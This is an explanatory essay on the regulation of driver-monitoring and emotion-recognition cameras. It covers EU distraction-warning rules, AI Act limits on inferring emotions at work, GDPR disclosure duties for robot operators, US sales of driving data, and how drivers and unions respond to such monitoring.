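The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* reported that when the distraction rule took full effect, safety researchers welcomed the warnings, while privacy advocates were wary of a camera that is always on. In FleetPoint's *Your new car is legally required to spy on you*, Miguel Fornés, information security manager at the privacy company Incogni, argued that a hacker or a faulty update could turn the camera into a live feed, that insurers and investigators would want footage after a crash, and that the law did not define a storage period. IBTimes UK's *Every New EU Car Now Watches Your Every Move* added that the rule does not provide for an independent audit.

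Others worry about future uses of driver-monitoring cameras. Tuccille's *Europe Requires Cameras in Cars To Monitor Drivers* quotes the journalist Michael Harley's warning that recording drivers would take only new software and a storage device. Blaze Media's *Europe says your new car should watch you. Will America be next?* (2026) makes a similar point about new regulations.

| Objection | What the text already settles | What depends on later software or law |
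|---|---|---|
| The camera could identify the driver | The distraction warning system may not identify anyone | Whether another feature uses the same camera to do so |
| Insurers and investigators will get the footage | Third parties may not have access at any time | Whether lawmakers add an exception |
| Nobody knows how long the car keeps data | The system must delete data immediately after processing | How regulators decide when processing has ended |
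| An update or an attack could expose the camera | Sending the data to outsiders would break the rule | Whether the car's software is secure |
| Nobody checks where the data go | Very little | Whether regulators require audits |

The objection about storage is weaker than critics suggest, because "immediately" is a strict limit even without a number of seconds. But that limit is hard to reconcile with another clause, which lets manufacturers adapt warnings to "previous events" and the driver's behaviour. A system that warns a driver sooner because she looked away ten minutes ago has to keep some record of it. It could store a count of her glances and delete the images, but the rule doesn't specify this.

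The objections about audits and software are stronger. The official spot checks cover whether the warnings work. Roadworthiness inspectors must be able to check the software's integrity where the car's electronics allow it. This might reveal tampering, but it would not show where a manufacturer's own software sends data. Deletion limits what an attacker can steal from past trips, but it cannot protect a live image.

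The data limits in Article 6(3) also apply only to particular warning systems, not to every camera in the car. They do not clearly cover the monitor that may replace the distraction warning during partial automation, although data protection law does.

Fornés also doubted that drivers can give meaningful consent when they have little choice but to accept a carmaker's terms. That criticism is fair for connected services, but Article 6(3) has no exception for drivers who agree to share the data. The next formal opportunity to change the rules is a review due by 7 July 2027, in which the Commission could recommend audits or wider use of the data.

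### Fatigue and emotion under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, the official explanation on ai-act-law.eu, lists states such as anger, sadness and satisfaction. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents don't count. Detecting an obvious expression or gesture doesn't count either, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

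"Biometric" has a broader meaning here than in the distraction rule. The definition in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3* covers data from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, whether or not the data identify that person. A carmaker can therefore correctly call its camera non-biometric under the distraction rule even if the camera produces biometric data under the broader legal definition.

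Several of the state estimates in this field are not clearly emotions or physical states. High workload is not on the list of emotions, but it isn't obviously a physical state like pain. Inagaki's system inferred from mirror checks that a truck driver intended to change lanes. The Act's definition mentions intentions, but all the examples in the recital are emotions, so it is unclear whether a planned lane change counts.

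The EU AI Act bans AI that infers emotions at work or in education. These systems are intrusive and can lead to unfair treatment where one side has much more power, according to the text of Recital 44 reprinted by the German data protection firm DATUREX. The ban does not cover systems sold strictly for medical or safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* says the scope of the definition and the exceptions is "not entirely straightforward".

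Where emotion recognition is legal, the organisation using it must tell people it is operating. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the notice must come no later than a person's first exposure to the system. myctrl.tools' *Article 50.3* sets out an exception for systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime.

This duty requires less than robot-of-human transparency. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the organisation doesn't have to state the system's purpose. A notice reading "Emotion recognition is in use" could be enough, even if the machine never tells people what it has concluded about them. The duty excludes personal, non-professional use, so a daughter who sets up an emotion-reading robot for her mother at home would not have to tell her mother about it under this article.

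In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed parts of the Act but did not change the dates for the workplace ban or the duty to inform.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Did the amendment move the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | No |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | No |
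| Duties for high-risk uses, including employment and permitted emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | Yes, from 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Yes |

The postponement affects emotion recognition because, as Addleshaw Goddard point out, it counts as high-risk unless the Act bans it. National Law Review also lists employment among the delayed areas. Until December 2027, an employer may have to disclose a permitted emotion recognition system without yet having to meet the Act's stricter requirements. The amendment also moved robots that count as machinery under separate machinery rules, to which the Commission must add matching AI requirements by August 2028.

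### A truck camera that reports drowsiness and anger

Suppose a haulage company in the EU fits a camera that analyses a driver's face and sends her manager two alerts, "drowsy" and "angry". The camera would have to be separate from the truck's mandatory warning systems, because sending their data to a manager would break the closed loop.

| Question | "Drowsy" | "Angry" |
|---|---|---|
| Is this emotion recognition? | No, fatigue is a physical state | Yes |
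| Does the workplace ban apply? | No | Yes, unless the system is strictly for safety or medical reasons |
| Must the company announce the system under the AI Act's emotion rules? | No | Yes, if the system is legal |
| Could high-risk duties apply from December 2027? | Yes, if the company uses it to evaluate staff | Yes, if the system is legal |
| Does data protection law apply? | Yes | Yes |

The company might argue that angry drivers are dangerous. That argument is strongest if the camera only prompts the driver to take a break and stores nothing. It is much weaker if the manager uses the alerts to judge how the driver treats customers, because the system then has a purpose other than safety. The safety exception could still apply if the alert goes to the manager, since he might call her in for a rest, but the company would have to explain why warning the driver wasn't enough.

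Relabelling the alert would not help. If the camera reported "frowning" and the manager took this as a sign of anger, the company would still be inferring an emotion from an expression. Whether the camera counted as an emotion recognition system could depend on whether the software or only the manager drew the inference.

Because the AI Act's emotion rules exclude fatigue, they protect the driver from a false "angry" alert but not a false "drowsy" one, even though either could just as easily make her lose a shift. If she is wrongly flagged as drowsy, she has to rely mainly on data protection law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this law continues to apply alongside the Act.

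### What a robot's operator has to disclose

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to a robot's operator whenever the robot processes personal data in the course of the operator's work. *Robots and Transparency* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) explains that under the GDPR, the organisation responsible for the data must tell people who it is, which data it handles, why and for how long. It must give this information in clear, plain language and make it easy to find.

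A clinic that uses a robot exercise trainer like Gymmy might tell a new user: "The camera tracks your joints and counts your repetitions. Your physiotherapist can see the results. We delete them after six months." She would then know about the monitoring, but not about the robot's estimate that her left arm is getting weaker.

The GDPR goes further by letting people ask for a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, which can include conclusions about them as well as measurements. The organisation normally has a month to reply. That is soon enough for someone to challenge a report about their arm, but too late to help a driver who is falling asleep. They will receive no copy if the system has already deleted the data, as distraction warning systems in Europe must.

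People also have a right not to have significant decisions about them made solely by automated processing. If the haulage company's software suspended every driver with ten drowsiness alerts, a suspended driver could give her side, request an explanation and ask for a human to review the decision. This right may not apply when a manager reads the alerts and makes the decision himself, even if he nearly always follows the software.

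Felzmann and colleagues point out that a healthcare robot involves many people besides its user, including managers, care staff, relatives, the developer and the companies that run its infrastructure. The user may see only the robot, and because people tend to relate to robots as if they were alive, she may not realise that a friendly robot trainer is collecting data. A form she signed on the first day does little to correct this. Felzmann and colleagues consider a simple tick box ethically inadequate, because consent requires that people understand what they are agreeing to and are free to refuse.

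Felzmann and colleagues found less agreement on how to do better. Studies of transparency in robots have mixed results, and Kerstin Fischer, whom they cite, warns that an assistive robot that reveals too much about its information processing could make interaction less natural. That is a reason to time disclosures carefully. A robot could say "Your physiotherapist will see today's results" at the end of a session, without interrupting the exercises. Felzmann and colleagues say researchers still need to find out which methods work for people with dementia. Deciding what a carer should hear makes the problem harder.

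### The sale of driving data in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and regulators have mostly acted after companies had shared the data. According to Tuccille, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2024 that some drivers' insurance premiums had risen unexpectedly because their cars had sent driving data to the manufacturer. Blaze Media reports that carmakers including General Motors and Honda had given data brokers information on hard braking, rapid acceleration, speeding and the time of day people drove. The brokers supplied insurers with information that helped them set prices.

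General Motors ended the arrangement. According to IBTimes UK, the company agreed to pay $12.75 million to settle allegations that it had not properly disclosed the programme. Under a separate settlement first announced in January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, barred the company for five years from giving drivers' location and behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies.

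The case shows how a measurement can lose its context on the way to an insurer. A driver who brakes hard to avoid a child has done the right thing, but the record contains only the hard braking. These data came from the car's movement, not from a camera facing the driver, so the case doesn't show that carmakers have sold estimates of attention. An attention score would have the same weakness, though, since a low score might come from distraction or from reflections on the driver's glasses.

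Police and prosecutors may also see this data. Fornés notes that US prosecutors have used data from Tesla's cabin cameras and crash recorders in manslaughter cases to show that drivers were inattentive. Such evidence can be legitimate, and the families of people killed in crashes have a strong interest in it. But the Philadelphia monitor rated a driver as attentive while she was probably looking at a phone. A court should therefore see the images or gaze measurements, where they exist, as well as the system's conclusion.

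The 2021 law on impaired driving could eventually put a monitor in every new American car. The definition Tuccille quotes covers what the technology must detect and how it may limit the car's operation, but not who may see the result. In February 2026, NHTSA said that detection near the legal alcohol limit still had an unacceptably high error rate, so lawmakers have time to restrict who may see the data before the equipment becomes standard.

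### What drivers, pilots and their unions accept

Many ordinary drivers switch off assistance they find annoying. Tuccille cites a British survey of more than 1,500 drivers in which 54% had deactivated at least one of five common features. That figure covers several kinds of assistance, so it is weak evidence about drivers' views of cameras in particular. In the IIHS survey of Subaru owners, most left their driver monitor on. Some drivers may tape over the lens and put up with the failure signal.

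Professional drivers have more to lose, because the person who receives the data may control their pay. In a 2023 survey by the American Transportation Research Institute, a trucking research organisation, drivers who worked with driver-facing cameras gave them an average approval rating of just over 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. The rating may reflect several complaints, such as false alarms, fear of discipline and lack of privacy in a cab where some drivers also sleep, so it doesn't show how drivers would rate a camera that reported only to them.

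Unions have negotiated over what data employers can collect and how they can use it. The Teamsters, a large American union, won a ban on driver-facing video cameras in UPS delivery vehicles in their 2023 contract. The ban prevents UPS from misusing footage, but it also rules out a camera that would warn only the driver.

Airlines offer a less restrictive model. Many of them analyse routine flight data to find risky patterns, such as approaches that are too fast. In the United States, the aviation regulator may not use data from an approved programme to punish an airline or its pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Usually only a "gatekeeper", often from the pilots' union, can link a flight to its crew and talk to them about it. These programmes record what the aircraft did, and pilots might be less willing to accept the same arrangement for data about their eyelids or heartbeat.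 In the European research on reduced crews, pilots were already reluctant to wear body sensors.

A haulage company could still use the idea. Each driver would see her own drowsiness estimates immediately, while the company would receive only monthly totals for the fleet, and a gatekeeper would contact any driver whose record looked dangerous. This would work better in a large fleet, because a manager with only three drivers could probably guess who had produced the alerts.
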